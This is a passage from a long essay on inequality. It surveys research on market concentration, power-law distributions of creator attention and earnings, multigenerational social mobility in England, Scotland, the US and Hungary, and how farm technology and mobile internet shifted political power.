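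The labour share of a whole industry can fall even if it stays the same in every firm. If the leading firm pays 40 percent of its output to workers and its rivals pay 60 percent, workers receive 56 percent overall when the leader produces a fifth of the total, and 50 percent when it produces half.

Autor and colleagues tested this with American census records on firms in six broad sectors since 1982. Sales became more concentrated in most industries, and the labour share fell most where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from sales moving to firms with low labour shares, and relatively little from a general fall within firms. Other rich countries showed similar patterns.

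Some economists blame weak enforcement of American competition law instead. Autor and colleagues reply that trends were similar in Europe, where authorities have been tougher on large firms, and that the industries that became more concentrated also became more productive and innovative. Others argue that the fall in labor's share of income depends on how statisticians count spending on software and other intangible assets. Autor and colleagues answer that accounting rules cannot explain why payrolls fell relative to sales.

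Later research has cast more doubt on parts of this explanation. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton argued in 2020 that, after removing housing and the self-employed from the figures, the labour share had fallen in the United States but stayed roughly stable in the large European economies. That weakens the claim that superstar firms have had the same effect everywhere. In a 2021 study of American factories, Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent agreed that production had moved towards plants with low labour shares, but found that most of these plants had started with higher labour shares, which fell as they grew. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that concentration in the United States has risen nationally while falling locally, so a town may have more shops even as a few chains grow.

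It is well established that large American firms have grown, but not how much the internet contributed. Foreign competition and cheaper computers could also explain the growth, and the census records cannot separate their effects from the internet's.

### The arithmetic of attention

A few creators have millions of followers and most have very few. Follower counts often roughly follow a power law, in which the number of people above a given level falls by the same proportion each time the level doubles. The Pareto exponent, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, measures how fast it falls. With an exponent of 2, a quarter as many people are above the doubled level, and with an exponent of 1, half as many, so a lower exponent means more inequality.

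Suppose the follower counts of 10,000 creators follow a power law with an exponent of 2, and the least popular has 100 followers. The number with more than 1,000 followers, ten times the minimum, is 10,000 divided by 10², or 100 creators, who make up the top 1 percent. With an exponent of 2, creators above any given follower count average twice that count, so all creators average 200 followers and the top 1 percent average 2,000. The top 1 percent therefore have 200,000 of the 2 million followers, or 10 percent.

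The physicist Mark Newman gives the general rule in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. If *a* is the exponent and is greater than 1, the top fraction *P* of people have

share = P^(1 − 1/a)

Power laws can arise when being popular makes something more popular. *Rich-Get-Richer* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2026) uses a model in which some clicks go to creators at random and the rest go in proportion to the clicks each creator already has. The power law's exponent is 1 divided by the fraction of clicks in the second group. The table combines this formula with Newman's rule.

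| Clicks that go to random creators | Exponent | Share of the top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 3 | 5 percent |
| Half | 2 | 10 percent |
| One third | 1.5 | 22 percent |
| One fifth | 1.25 | 40 percent |
| None | 1 | 53 percent of 10,000 creators' audience, 68 percent of a million creators' |

In the last row, the top 1 percent's share grows with the number of creators. The tenth most popular creator has a tenth of the leader's audience, and the hundredth has a hundredth. Under these conditions, making it easier for everyone to publish would make attention more unequal, even though each click follows the same rule as before.

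### What creators earn

Few platforms disclose what their creators earn. Strauss and colleagues used data for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024 from Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. Patreon does little to help creators find an audience, so most bring their fans from elsewhere. The researchers grouped creators by the one other platform they used, if any, and estimated an exponent for each group. Their exponents are one higher than those in the table because they use a different but equivalent formula.

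On the table's scale, the 2024 exponents were about 0.8 for YouTube creators, 0.84 for Instagram, 0.93 for Twitch and 0.94 for Facebook, compared with 1.24 for creators who used only Patreon and 1.35 for those on X, formerly Twitter. Instagram's exponent was about 1.1 in 2021, so earnings there became more unequal in the same period that the platform moved towards algorithmic recommendations. Across the three years, the median YouTube creator in the sample made $47 a month on Patreon, the average was $250, and the most successful made $87,802.

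Recommendation algorithms may have caused some of this, but Strauss and colleagues do not claim that they did. The number of Instagram creators in the data also grew by more than 40 percent between 2021 and 2024, and newcomers may have differed from those already there. By 2024, 58 percent of the creators on X made adult content, whose fans may be more willing to pay. About a third of all creators hid their earnings, and the most successful were especially likely to, so the economists had to estimate those amounts. Patreon provides a small part of most creators' income, and income from advertising and sponsorship may be divided even more unequally.

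The exponents alone don't give a reliable estimate of the top 1 percent's share. On X, the power law describes only about 5 percent of creators, and on most platforms the very highest earners make less than it predicts. Eduardo Altmann cautions in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) that figures calculated from such a law can fit the data much worse than the law itself.

### A stable shape and changing winners

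Attention has stayed about as unequal from one week to the next, at least on the platforms researchers have examined. In *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026) measured how unequally posts, likes and comments were distributed among users of X, YouTube and Gab, a social network with loose moderation, in each five-day period. Ordinary Gini coefficients would have been too close to 1, the maximum, to compare, so they first compressed the largest numbers with logarithms, and many of the results were still close to 1.

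Most of the figures changed little over time, and discussions on the same platform were similarly unequal whether the topic was NASA or the war in Ukraine. But posting became more concentrated on X before a 2021 climate summit, and among YouTube channels tracked for more than a decade. The X and Gab data each cover about a year or less, so they are weak evidence about the long run. They do not contradict the Patreon results, which compare earnings three years apart.

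Pecile and colleagues conclude that the inequality comes from limited attention and the basic structure of platforms, and would survive surface-level changes. Gab's looser rules did not make it more equal, which supports this conclusion. But they also suggest that recommendation systems may explain why each platform has its own typical level of inequality, and their comparison cannot separate the effect of these systems from that of attention and platform structure.

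A distribution can keep its shape while different people move to the top, just as a society can have high relative mobility without becoming more equal. Neither the Patreon study nor Pecile's followed the same creators over time to see whether they kept their rank. The rich-get-richer model predicts that they would. In that model, if a fifth of clicks go to random creators, the hundredth person to join a platform ends up with about six times the audience of the thousandth, who never catches up.

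Real audiences are less loyal to whoever came first. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. They divided many of the listeners into eight groups and showed each listener how often others in the same group had downloaded each song. Seeing these counts made downloads more unequal. It also made the most popular songs hard to predict, because they differed from group to group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but early luck mattered a lot for the rest.

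The most-subscribed YouTube channel has changed too. Felix Kjellberg, a Swede who filmed himself playing video games as PewDiePie, had the most subscribers for most of the period from 2013 to 2019. T-Series, an Indian record company founded in 1983, then overtook him, and the American Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, took the lead in 2024. Kjellberg and Donaldson became famous without a broadcaster or a record label, as the optimists of the 1990s had hoped people could. But all three depended on YouTube, which decides which videos to recommend and has belonged to Google since 2006.

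## Did families change places, or grow richer in the same order?

PewDiePie held first place on YouTube for about six years. Families change places in a society much more slowly, so tracking them takes records that span several generations.

Literacy, electricity, high-yielding seeds and the internet left most people better off than their grandparents, which is absolute mobility. Many sociologists expected industrial societies to have more relative mobility as well. They thought that as industry and schooling expanded, a person's position would depend more on achievement and less on their parents' class. *Comparing patterns of intergenerational class mobility using log-linear models* traces this theory partly to the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. The rival view is that privileged families find ways to keep their advantages in each new system.

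### Tracing a family's rank

Historians can follow fathers and sons from one census to another. Ward (2021), in *Intergenerational Mobility in American History*, started with boys recorded as living with their fathers in American censuses from 1850 onwards. He then looked for men with the same name, birthplace and approximate age 20 to 40 years later, and kept a match only if nobody else with that name and birthplace was born within two years of him. He matched only 3 to 6 percent of the boys. Such links also miss most women, who usually took their husband's surname.

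Matching a father with a stranger's son makes a society look more mobile than it was, because the two men's jobs are unrelated. Correct matches can have the same effect because a census records only the job a man reported on one occasion. When Ward found white fathers in a second census, only 51 to 63 percent had the same occupation as in the first. Some had really changed jobs, but when officials counted St Louis twice in 1880, a third of the recorded occupations differed between the counts. Such recording errors are unrelated to the son's occupation, so they weaken the apparent link between father and son.

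Averaging several records of the same father reduces the problem:

observed link = true link × V ÷ (V + E/T)

V is how much fathers' lasting status varies, E is how much random error varies in a single record, and T is the number of records. If the true link is 0.6 and E is half of V, the estimated link is 0.40 with one record, 0.48 with two and 0.51 with three. Similarly, averaging three records of each white father in Ward's data raised the estimated link by 23 to 30 percent.

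Error also complicates comparisons between periods. In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Clark, Cummins and Curtis point out that every index of occupational status contains an unknown amount of error, and that more error makes mobility look higher. A country whose records got worse could therefore seem to have become more mobile.

Solon (2018) recounts that the sociologist Robert Hodge thought a grandfather's occupation had little effect on his grandson's except through the father's, an old finding that poor records may also explain. On that view, a link of 0.4 between father and son implies 0.16 between grandfather and grandson and 0.06 between great-grandfather and great-grandson, so a family's advantage or disadvantage would almost disappear within a century. But if the measured link is only 0.4 because the records are poor, that advantage or disadvantage could last much longer.

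### English relatives since 1600

Clark (2023), in *The inheritance of social status*, tested how long a family's status lasts by comparing distant relatives. His database covers 422,374 people in England, born between 1600 and 2022. Most of the family trees came from amateur genealogists who try to trace everyone with a rare surname, such as Argall or Errey, which avoids favouring notable ancestors. He measured status by occupation, higher education, literacy (whether people could sign the marriage register), home value, company directorships and neighbourhood deprivation.

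The correlation in house values was 0.34 between siblings, 0.21 between first cousins, 0.14 between second cousins, 0.10 between third cousins and 0.08 between fourth cousins. The fourth cousins' shared ancestors were born in 1804 on average, and most of these cousins had probably never met. Clark allowed for regional differences in house prices, so living in the same part of the country does not fully explain the similarity.

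He found that each step through the family tree multiplies the correlation by 0.79. First cousins are two steps further apart than siblings, so their correlation should be 0.79 × 0.79, or 62 percent, of the siblings'. For house values, that predicts a correlation of 0.21 between first cousins, which is what he found. For fourth cousins it predicts 0.05, a little below the actual figure.

Estimates of the persistence of status between generations clustered around 0.79 across measures and periods. Wealth at death was even more persistent, with a factor of 0.84 for people born between 1780 and 1859 and 0.86 for those born between 1860 and 1919. Half the English population was illiterate in 1800, and primary schooling became compulsory in 1880, but Clark concludes that neither schooling nor the Industrial Revolution changed the underlying rate of mobility.

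On Clark's combined measure of modern status, the correlation is 0.40 between parent and child and 0.31 between grandparent and grandchild, which is 79 percent as large. The factor of 0.79 is this ratio, not the parent-child correlation. If only the parents' measured status mattered, the grandparent correlation would be 0.16. Other measures fit this pattern less well. For literacy, the grandparent correlation was only 58 percent of the parent correlation.

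### After three and five generations

The table shows how much of a family's original advantage or disadvantage would remain, on average, at different rates of persistence. The 0.4 row assumes that a typical parent-child correlation captures the whole link between one generation and the next.

| Persistence per generation | After one generation | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 percent | 6 percent | 1 percent |
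| 0.6 | 60 percent | 22 percent | 8 percent |
| 0.79 | 79 percent | 49 percent | 31 percent |
| 0.86 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 47 percent |

Suppose a family's underlying status is two standard deviations above average, higher than that of about 98 percent of families. With a persistence rate of 0.79, its great-grandchildren would on average rank above about 84 percent of people, and its descendants after five generations above about 73 percent. With a rate of 0.4, the figures would be 55 and 51 percent. Five generations take about 150 years, so if Clark is right, almost a third of the gap between two families in the 1870s would remain today. Individual descendants would vary widely around these averages, and the gap would eventually close.

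### Genes and everything else parents pass on

Why status lasts is a separate question from how long it lasts, and Clark's explanation is genetic. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out how similar relatives should be if a trait depends on many genes with small effects. With each step through the family tree, the similarity is multiplied by (1 + *m*)/2, where *m* is the correlation between the relevant genes of husband and wife. If people marry at random, *m* is 0 and the factor is 0.5. A factor of 0.79 requires an *m* of about 0.57, so spouses would have to be quite similar in the genes that affect status.

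Clark offers some evidence for a genetic explanation. He estimates from marriage records since 1837 that spouses' underlying status correlates at about 0.8. Sons who lost their fathers in childhood resembled them in occupation and education almost as much as other sons resembled theirs. A grandson's occupation and education could be predicted about as well from his maternal grandfather as from his paternal grandfather, as one would expect if both parents contribute genes equally. For wealth, the paternal grandfather mattered three times as much. Clark acknowledges that none of this proves genes cause social status.

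Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, object that Fisher's formula reveals genetic effects only if relatives share nothing else that affects the trait. Parents also pass on money, homes, knowledge and contacts, and more distant relatives can share less of these, just as they share fewer genes. In Clark's data on people born between 1780 and 1859, the types of relative whose fathers were more alike in wealth also tended to be more alike in occupation, with a correlation of 0.91.

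The evidence on fathers who died young does not remove this objection, because a boy could lose his father and still inherit the family's money, go to the same school and get a job through an uncle. Even a real genetic influence need not be fixed. *Heritability of education rises with intergenerational mobility* compares people born from the 1940s to the 1980s in ten countries, and finds that genes account for more of the differences in schooling where parents' schooling matters less.

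Benning and colleagues also found problems in Clark's statistics. In one group, his 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins came from only 1,878 people, many of whom he had counted repeatedly. When Benning's team used one pair per surname, the correlations between distant cousins were much higher. This makes the 0.79 estimate less reliable, but it does not imply that England was more mobile, since higher correlations mean that status fades more slowly.

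Their evidence on parents and children counts more strongly against the claim that mobility never changed. In Clark's own data, the correlation between parents and children generally fell over time. For occupation, it fell from 0.60 among men born in 1780–1859 to 0.51 among those born in 1860–1919. For higher education, it fell from 0.54 to 0.37. In his marriage records, the correlation between a groom's occupational status and his father's fell from 0.63 in 1837–59 to 0.34 in 1980–2021.

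A fall like this could mean that fathers mattered less or that occupation became a worse guide to status. Clark tries to remove the error that comes from using occupation by dividing the groom's correlation with his father-in-law by his correlation with his own father. The ratio has stayed close to 0.8, which suggests that people still marry partners of similar status. But the division also cancels out the link between father and son, so it cannot show whether that link weakened.

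In *Hereditarian Fallacies?*, Clark (2025) replied with further evidence that he considers consistent with direct genetic inheritance but not with cultural transmission. Even if he is right about culture, inherited wealth could produce much of the same pattern, so the genetic explanation remains unproven.

### Scotland from 1901 to 2001

Scottish records show a slow rise in relative mobility. *A long view of social mobility in Scotland* (Paterson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) links 84,057 boys in the 1871 census to their jobs in 1901, and compares them with men of the same age in surveys from 1974 and 2001. The share of men in a different class from their father rose from 52 percent in 1901 to 67 percent in 2001, and the whole increase was in upward moves. Professional and managerial jobs grew from 7 to 47 percent of the men's jobs, which made room for many of these moves, as new skilled jobs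 may have done near Norwegian power plants.

After removing the effect of the changing mix of jobs, the researchers estimated that an odds ratio of 6 between two classes in 1901 would have fallen to about 4 by 1974 and 3 by 2001. At the top, however, the sons of professionals and managers became more likely to stay in their father's class. False links would have made mobility in 1901 look higher than it was, so the real increase in mobility may have been larger.

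Mobility is hard to credit directly to industry or schools. In 1901 relative mobility was highest in farming counties, where sons were leaving the land, and it was no higher in counties where more children attended school. Paterson and colleagues also cite the economist Jason Long, who linked English censuses and found no sudden rise in mobility after the school reform of 1870. Another study they cite estimated that the father-son correlation in Britain fell by about 0.01 per decade during the twentieth century, a pace at which a correlation of 0.5 would take a hundred years to fall to 0.4.

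### Did America become less open?

Most historians thought the United States had moved in the opposite direction. *Long-term decline in intergenerational mobility in the United States since the 1850s* (2020), which used about 5 million linked records, found that the correlation between fathers' and sons' occupational rank rose from less than 0.17 to as much as 0.32. Most of the increase was among people born before 1900, when the country was industrialising.

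Ward argues that the early figures were low because of bad records and missing people. Most earlier studies left out Black families, many of whom had been enslaved and so did not appear by name in the 1850 and 1860 censuses. He added Black men from later censuses and assumed that those born in the South before emancipation had fathers at the bottom of the ranking. He also averaged two records of each father where he could. He ranked men by region and race as well as occupation, because a Southern farmer was usually poorer and less educated than a Northern one.

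With these corrections, the father-son link falls from 0.84 for men born around 1840 to 0.37 for those born around 1980. For white families alone, it falls from 0.73 to 0.38. Ward concludes that the country is more open now "mostly because opportunity was never that equal". This contradicts Clark's claim of a constant rate, although both think that earlier studies underestimated how much family mattered.

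However, the timing gives little support to the idea that industrialisation itself made it easier for families to change places. Ward's estimates of the link between a father's status and his son's were still between 0.61 and 0.84 for men born from 1840 to 1910, and his lowest estimates are for men born after the Second World War. The trend before then also depends on how he measures status. When he ranked white men by occupation alone, the link strengthened from the 1850s cohort to the 1910 one, as earlier researchers had found. His argument that early America was less open than historians had thought is therefore stronger than any explanation of why it changed.

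### Hungarian surnames under two regimes

One might expect a revolution to change families' social rank faster than economic growth does. After the Second World War, Hungary's communist government nationalised almost all industry, narrowed pay gaps and expanded secondary schooling, with the declared aim of favouring the working class. After 1989 Hungary became a market economy and income inequality rose.

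*Social Mobility and Political Regimes* (Bukowski, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used surnames to track the status of Hungarian families. Names ending in -y, such as Sárközy, had been common among nobles since the eighteenth century, and Hungarians have not been free to adopt one since the 1880s. The twenty most common surnames had belonged mainly to ordinary people. The economists compared each group's share of new doctors with its share of the population to estimate the group's average status. If 1 percent of all young people become doctors and 3 percent of a group do, the group's average status is about 0.45 standard deviations above the mean, assuming that status follows a bell curve with the same spread in every group.

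In the 1950s people with -y names were 4 times as common among medical graduates as in the population, and in the 2010s they were 2.6 times as common. Over the same period, the ratio for people with the twenty most common surnames rose from 0.57 to 0.91. The economists estimate that the overall persistence of status was between 0.6 and 0.8 per generation, and much the same under communism and capitalism. There was also no clear break after 1989 among technical university graduates, inventors or people listed in a Hungarian "Who is Who".

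The regimes did change who sat in Parliament. Under Stalinism, the share of members with high-status surnames fell to match those surnames' share of the population. It began to recover in the 1960s, and by 1985 high-status surnames were as over-represented in Parliament as among doctors. Their share jumped again at the first free election in 1990. But for about the first twenty years of communist rule, low-status surnames were less common in Parliament than among doctors.

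Hungary's communists narrowed the gaps between ranks much more than they changed which families held them. Income inequality was low in Hungary and five other communist countries shortly before the transition from communism, with Gini coefficients between about 0.20 and 0.25. A nobleman's grandson could still become a doctor more easily than a peasant's grandson could, but doctors had a much smaller pay advantage than in the West.

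These figures describe groups of people with similar surnames, and individuals may be much more mobile. If differences between surname groups make up 5 percent of all differences in status and persist at a rate of 0.8, while differences within the groups persist at 0.4, the overall rate is only 0.42. This may partly explain why *Surnames and Social Mobility* (Clark and Cummins, 2013) found much higher persistence in England than the usual parent-child correlations of 0.2 to 0.6.

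Clark goes further, proposing that the rate is about 0.75 in almost every society. Pleinen (2022), in *Of Tax, Crime, and Happiness*, reports the sociologist Ineke Maas's objection that the figures look uniform partly because Clark corrected some cases for migration and not others. Pleinen adds that Clark does not define his "elite" clearly, and that an Oxford degree did not bring the same position in the thirteenth century as in the twentieth. These objections apply less to the Hungarian comparison, because it covers one country over less than seventy years and the share of young people who became doctors stayed near 1 percent.

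### American great-grandchildren

Census data also support the claim that status lasts longer than ordinary father-son figures imply, so the claim does not depend on surnames or Clark's family trees. Ward, Buckles and Price (2025), in *Like Great-Grandparent, Like Great-Grandchild?*, linked 2.5 million Americans to their great-grandfathers in censuses from 1850 to 1940. Among white families, a third of the original differences in economic status remained after three generations, or about 0.69 per generation. With Black families included, about half remained, or 0.79 per generation.

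The second figure matches Clark's, but Ward and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two figures to the slow closing of the gap between Black and white families. Once they corrected for errors in the records, ordinary father-son links accounted for most of the long-run persistence within each race. There is good evidence in both countries that status is long-lasting, but not that it persists at a constant rate that schooling and industry cannot change. The British and American evidence suggests that persistence has fallen since the nineteenth century, though usually too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

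The ranking of whole groups has changed less than the ranking of families within them. Ward cites an estimate that 99 percent of the income gap between Black and white Americans carried over from one generation to the next between 1980 and 2010. At that rate, 97 percent would remain after three generations. In Hungary, people with surnames associated with the Roma minority fell further behind under both regimes. These surnames were about half as common among new doctors as in the population in the 1950s, and a third as common in the 2010s. This was the only group the economists studied that moved away from the average. However, they chose many of the names because they had spread quickly since 1998, which may also have picked out poor families with many children who were not Roma.

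## Did new wealth give political power to people who had none?

Hungary's communist revolution changed who sat in Parliament much faster than it changed who became a doctor. Many social scientists have expected economic growth to give ordinary people political power gradually, without a revolution. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the best-known version of this theory in 1959. He argued that industry, cities, wealth and education grow together and bring democracy. In his account, fewer poor people support extremists as they become more secure, and the rich find it easier to accept that the poor should vote as their ways of life become more alike. Education is a doubtful part of the theory, since many undemocratic governments built schools to teach obedience.

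### Are rich countries democratic because they are rich?

*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) tested Lipset's theory on 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. It used a score from 0 to 1 that reflects whether a country has free elections, competing parties and an opposition with real influence. Countries in the richer half of the sample averaged 0.78, and those in the poorer half 0.36.

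Wealth may not be the reason for this difference. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two countries have had very different histories since colonial times, which could have shaped both their incomes and their politics. The economists therefore compared each country with itself, asking, for example, whether Colombia became more democratic than usual for Colombia after its income had risen faster than incomes elsewhere. This method, called controlling for country fixed effects, removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same throughout the period.

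Without this step, their estimates imply that doubling a country's income raises its democracy score by about 0.05 over the next five years. With it, the rise is about 0.007, with a margin of error from roughly −0.04 to 0.055. That range just includes 0.05, so this result alone is weak evidence against Lipset. But the economists also found no link between changes in income and changes in democracy over the whole twentieth century. They found no positive effect of income either when they looked only at growth predicted by a country's past savings or its trading partners' incomes.

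Over the past 500 years, the countries that grew most became more democratic. Acemoglu and his co-authors think that events such as colonisation set some societies on a path towards prosperity and democracy, and others towards poverty and dictatorship. Among former colonies, the link disappears once they account for population density in 1500, the date of independence and early limits on rulers' power. They accept that income might still promote democracy slowly, over centuries.

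A comment with the same title, *Income and Democracy*, from the Kiel Institute in Germany, argues that the method was bound to find no significant effect and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. Comparing each country only with itself discards most of the differences in income, which Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge can make errors in the data matter more. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (Cervellati, Jung and colleagues, 2012) found that income has significant effects, which differ between former colonies and other countries. In the version published in 2014, the effect was positive in countries that had never been colonies and negative in former colonies, so the two could cancel out in an average.

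These replies make it hard to argue that growth never leads to democracy, but Cervellati's results also contradict Lipset's general rule. South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s and Taiwan in the 1990s, both after decades of rapid growth. China has since grown at least as fast without becoming a democracy.

A national score also shows little about which people gained influence. India has let all adults vote since its first general election in 1951–52, but a single party governed it for decades. The Green Revolution is the best-documented case of a technology helping outsiders challenge such a party.

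### Indian farmers against the Congress party

The Congress party led India's independence movement and won every national election until 1977. Its leaders came mainly from cities and the upper castes. In the countryside, it relied on landlords to deliver the votes of peasants who depended on them, according to *Agrarian and Political Transformation in the Developing World*, a summary of a book project by Aditya Dasgupta.

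Dasgupta argues in *Technological Change and Political Turnover* (2018) that high-yielding crop varieties gave farmers both a motive and the means to challenge Congress. Farmers who had grown food mostly for their own families began to sell it, and needed fertiliser, pesticide and electricity for their wells. The government supplied or subsidised much of this. It also bought grain at a price it set, which mattered more to farmers as larger harvests pushed down the market price. A farmer's profit now depended partly on decisions in the state capital and in local cooperatives. Higher incomes also helped farmers pay for their own campaigns and organisations.

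Dasgupta matched more than 20,000 election races between 1957 and 1987 with the share of farmland under HYVs in each district. Districts that adopted the seeds early may have differed from the others in other ways. Because the seeds needed water, he instead compared how election results changed in irrigated and dry districts after the seeds arrived in 1965–66.

Dasgupta found that high-yielding crop varieties played a pivotal role in the rise of agrarian opposition parties and the decline of India's Congress party. An early version of the study, *Development and Dominant Parties*, simulated how many seats Congress would have won without the new seeds and reached the same conclusion.

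Greater wealth alone does not seem to explain the change. In an extract from the 2018 study, published by ThePrint as *Game-changing Green Revolution may have led to Congress party's decline in India*, Dasgupta compares the effect of the seeds with that of good rainfall. Rain also made farmers richer, but it didn't make them more dependent on government policy or better able to organise, and he concludes that wealth by itself would not have weakened Congress to the same extent. The comparison is imperfect because a good monsoon lasts one season, and a family that expects to stay richer may behave differently from one that has had a lucky year.

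The order of events fits the theory only roughly. Congress lost power in several states in 1967, when few farmers had grown the new seeds. In 1971, after the seeds had spread widely, Indira Gandhi's wing of the party won two thirds of the seats in the national parliament, as *Economic Policy and Political Gains* recounts. It lost the 1977 election after she suspended civil liberties and jailed her opponents, which probably drove away more voters than any change in farming. It was back in office by 1980.

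Comparing districts removes the effect of national events that influenced all districts equally, so these events don't refute Dasgupta's finding. But the government also directed more fertiliser and credit to irrigated areas, so he measured the effect of the whole package, not just the seeds. The seeds probably gave the agrarian parties a lasting base of support, while other events determined when Congress lost office.

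Charan Singh, a politician from the Jat farming caste, rose to national office with that support. He left Congress in 1967 and became chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, leading an opposition coalition. His party later joined the Janata coalition that defeated Congress in 1977. As finance minister in 1979, he cut the tax on fertiliser, and he was briefly prime minister later that year.

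### Which farmers, and what about labourers?

The main beneficiaries were what Dasgupta calls the "middle peasantry", farmers of mostly lower and intermediate caste who owned enough land to profit from the seeds. Estimates put them at about 30 percent of Indians. They had formerly been excluded, but they were far from the poorest people in their villages.

The higher grain prices they wanted from the government could make labourers worse off. In the invented village with one large owner, if the government raised the price of grain by a fifth after everyone had adopted the new seeds, the large owner's income would rise by 33 percent and the smallholder's by 29 percent. A labourer who spends half his income on grain would be able to buy about 9 percent less, unless his wage rose too.

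The seeds did not give labourers a party of their own or win votes for the left-wing parties that might have represented them. Many labourers were Dalits, and the party that eventually won power in the name of Dalits in Uttar Pradesh grew out of an association of government employees. Its leader, Mayawati, became the state's chief minister in 1995. India's constitution had reserved public jobs and seats in parliament for Dalits, so their political rise owed more to law than to farming.

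The farming castes met resistance when they tried to turn political power into other kinds of status. In 1990 a government led by the Janata Dal, a party with strong support among them, announced plans to reserve 27 percent of central government jobs for "backward" castes ranked above the Dalits. Upper-caste students protested violently, and some set themselves on fire. Broadstreet's *Technological shocks and democratic politics*, a comparison of Dasgupta's studies of India and the United States, describes this as a backlash against castes trying to use their new wealth to gain education and social standing.

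### Pumps on the Great Plains

New farm technology had a different political effect in the United States. In the 1890s, poor farmers on the Great Plains supported the Populist Party, which wanted to nationalise the railways and help people in debt. Today most of the region votes heavily for the Republican Party, which favours lower taxes and less regulation. Dasgupta and Ramirez attribute part of this change to irrigation in *Explaining Rural Conservatism* (2024).

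The Ogallala Aquifer, an underground body of water, lies beneath parts of eight states. Until the 1940s, farmers on the plains mostly raised groundwater with windmills, which supplied enough for a household and its animals but not for large fields. After the Second World War, they began pumping much more with petrol engines. The centre pivot, patented in 1952, spread the water over a huge circle with a rotating arm. Only farmers with water beneath them could benefit, so Dasgupta and Ramirez compared counties above the aquifer with others in the same state.

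Before the war, the two kinds of county voted much alike. Afterwards, the Republican vote share rose faster above the aquifer. The estimated size of the effect depends on how far from the aquifer's edge the comparison extends. *Donor-pool calibration matters*, a 2026 replication, reproduced the original results and added a comparison within a narrower band. The table shows the extra Republican gain, in percentage points, between 1920–40 and 1980–2000 in a county entirely above the aquifer.

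| Counties compared | President | Senate | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 200 km of the edge | 9.7 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Within 100 km | 7.2 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Within 50 km | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Distant counties may differ from those above the aquifer in other ways, which would make the estimates for the wider bands too high. But a cattle yard that depends on irrigated maize may hire people who live just across the boundary and change how they vote, which would make the narrowest band's estimates too low. An effect of 5 to 10 points in presidential elections seems reasonable.

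Dasgupta and Ramirez attribute the shift to changes in farming. Many small farmers could not afford the pumps, machinery and land, and farmers who stayed bought out those who left. The average farm on the Great Plains was worth about $200,000 in the 1930s and more than $1.5 million by the 1970s, in 2016 dollars. Owners of such farms had more to lose from taxes and regulation. Cattle yards and meatpacking plants followed the irrigated crops, and whole towns came to depend on them.

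Sociologists visited Haskell County, Kansas, which lies above the aquifer, in 1940, 1965 and 1993. In 1940, after years of drought and dust storms, the sociologist Earl Bell found few differences in rank, and everyone he interviewed said that government help had kept them on the land. By 1965 the average farm covered 1,200 acres. When asked to name the county's leaders, residents listed eight or nine people, all big farmers. Many farmers now thought they could produce more if the government withdrew its controls.

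The workers on the new farms gained little influence. Many were seasonal migrants from Mexico who could not vote, and seven of the ten Great Plains states passed laws that weakened unions. Many of the poor farmers who had once supported the left moved away, so some of the Republican gain may have come from their departure rather than from voters changing their minds. Republican victories also don't by themselves show that ordinary voters lost power. The evidence that a few wealthy farmers came to dominate politics is strongest for Haskell County, which may not be typical.

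In both countries, the farmers who gained from a new technology used their influence to defend the income it gave them. In India they were numerous and had been outsiders. On the Great Plains the technology reduced the number of farmers, and their interests increasingly resembled those of other business owners.

### Mobile internet and trust in governments

The internet can be politically useful to people who own no land, unlike new seeds or pumps. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 with maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for people to watch videos and browse freely on a phone.

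In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access to 3G during the decade. The economists estimate that this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent, and raised the share of people who thought the government corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 percent. Confidence had not been falling before 3G arrived. They found a similar effect when they checked the result using lightning, which damages network equipment and slows the spread of coverage. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves, did not change.

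People with 3G seem to have gained accurate information about their governments. Reports of corruption damaged a government's reputation more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. The effect was stronger among rural people and those with less education or income, who may have had fewer other sources of news.

Voters in Europe acted on their discontent. Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies and found that the typical expansion of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Governing parties lost votes even when they were populists themselves. Poorer voters had become better able to punish a government, but they did not necessarily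 get one that served them better. The researchers could not tell how much of the populists' gain came from accurate information and how much from false stories.

In Malaysia, cable internet helped weaken a coalition that had dominated politics for about forty years, according to research by the economist Luke Miner.

3G also spread where governments censored the internet, but there it did not reduce confidence in them. Where governments controlled newspapers and television but left the internet open, 3G reduced confidence more than elsewhere, because people could now find independent news.

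In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of officials online but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets. Criticism was less dangerous to the government than the ability to organise, which Dasgupta thinks Indian farmers gained from high-yielding crop varieties.

Many people also don't look for what the censors hide, so internet access alone did not make them better informed about their rulers. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave Beijing university students free software for reaching blocked websites. Nearly half never activated it, and almost none of the others spent time on foreign news sites. When the researchers also paid students to answer quizzes about foreign news, those students kept reading it after the payments stopped and became more critical of the government.

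### Governments that live on oil

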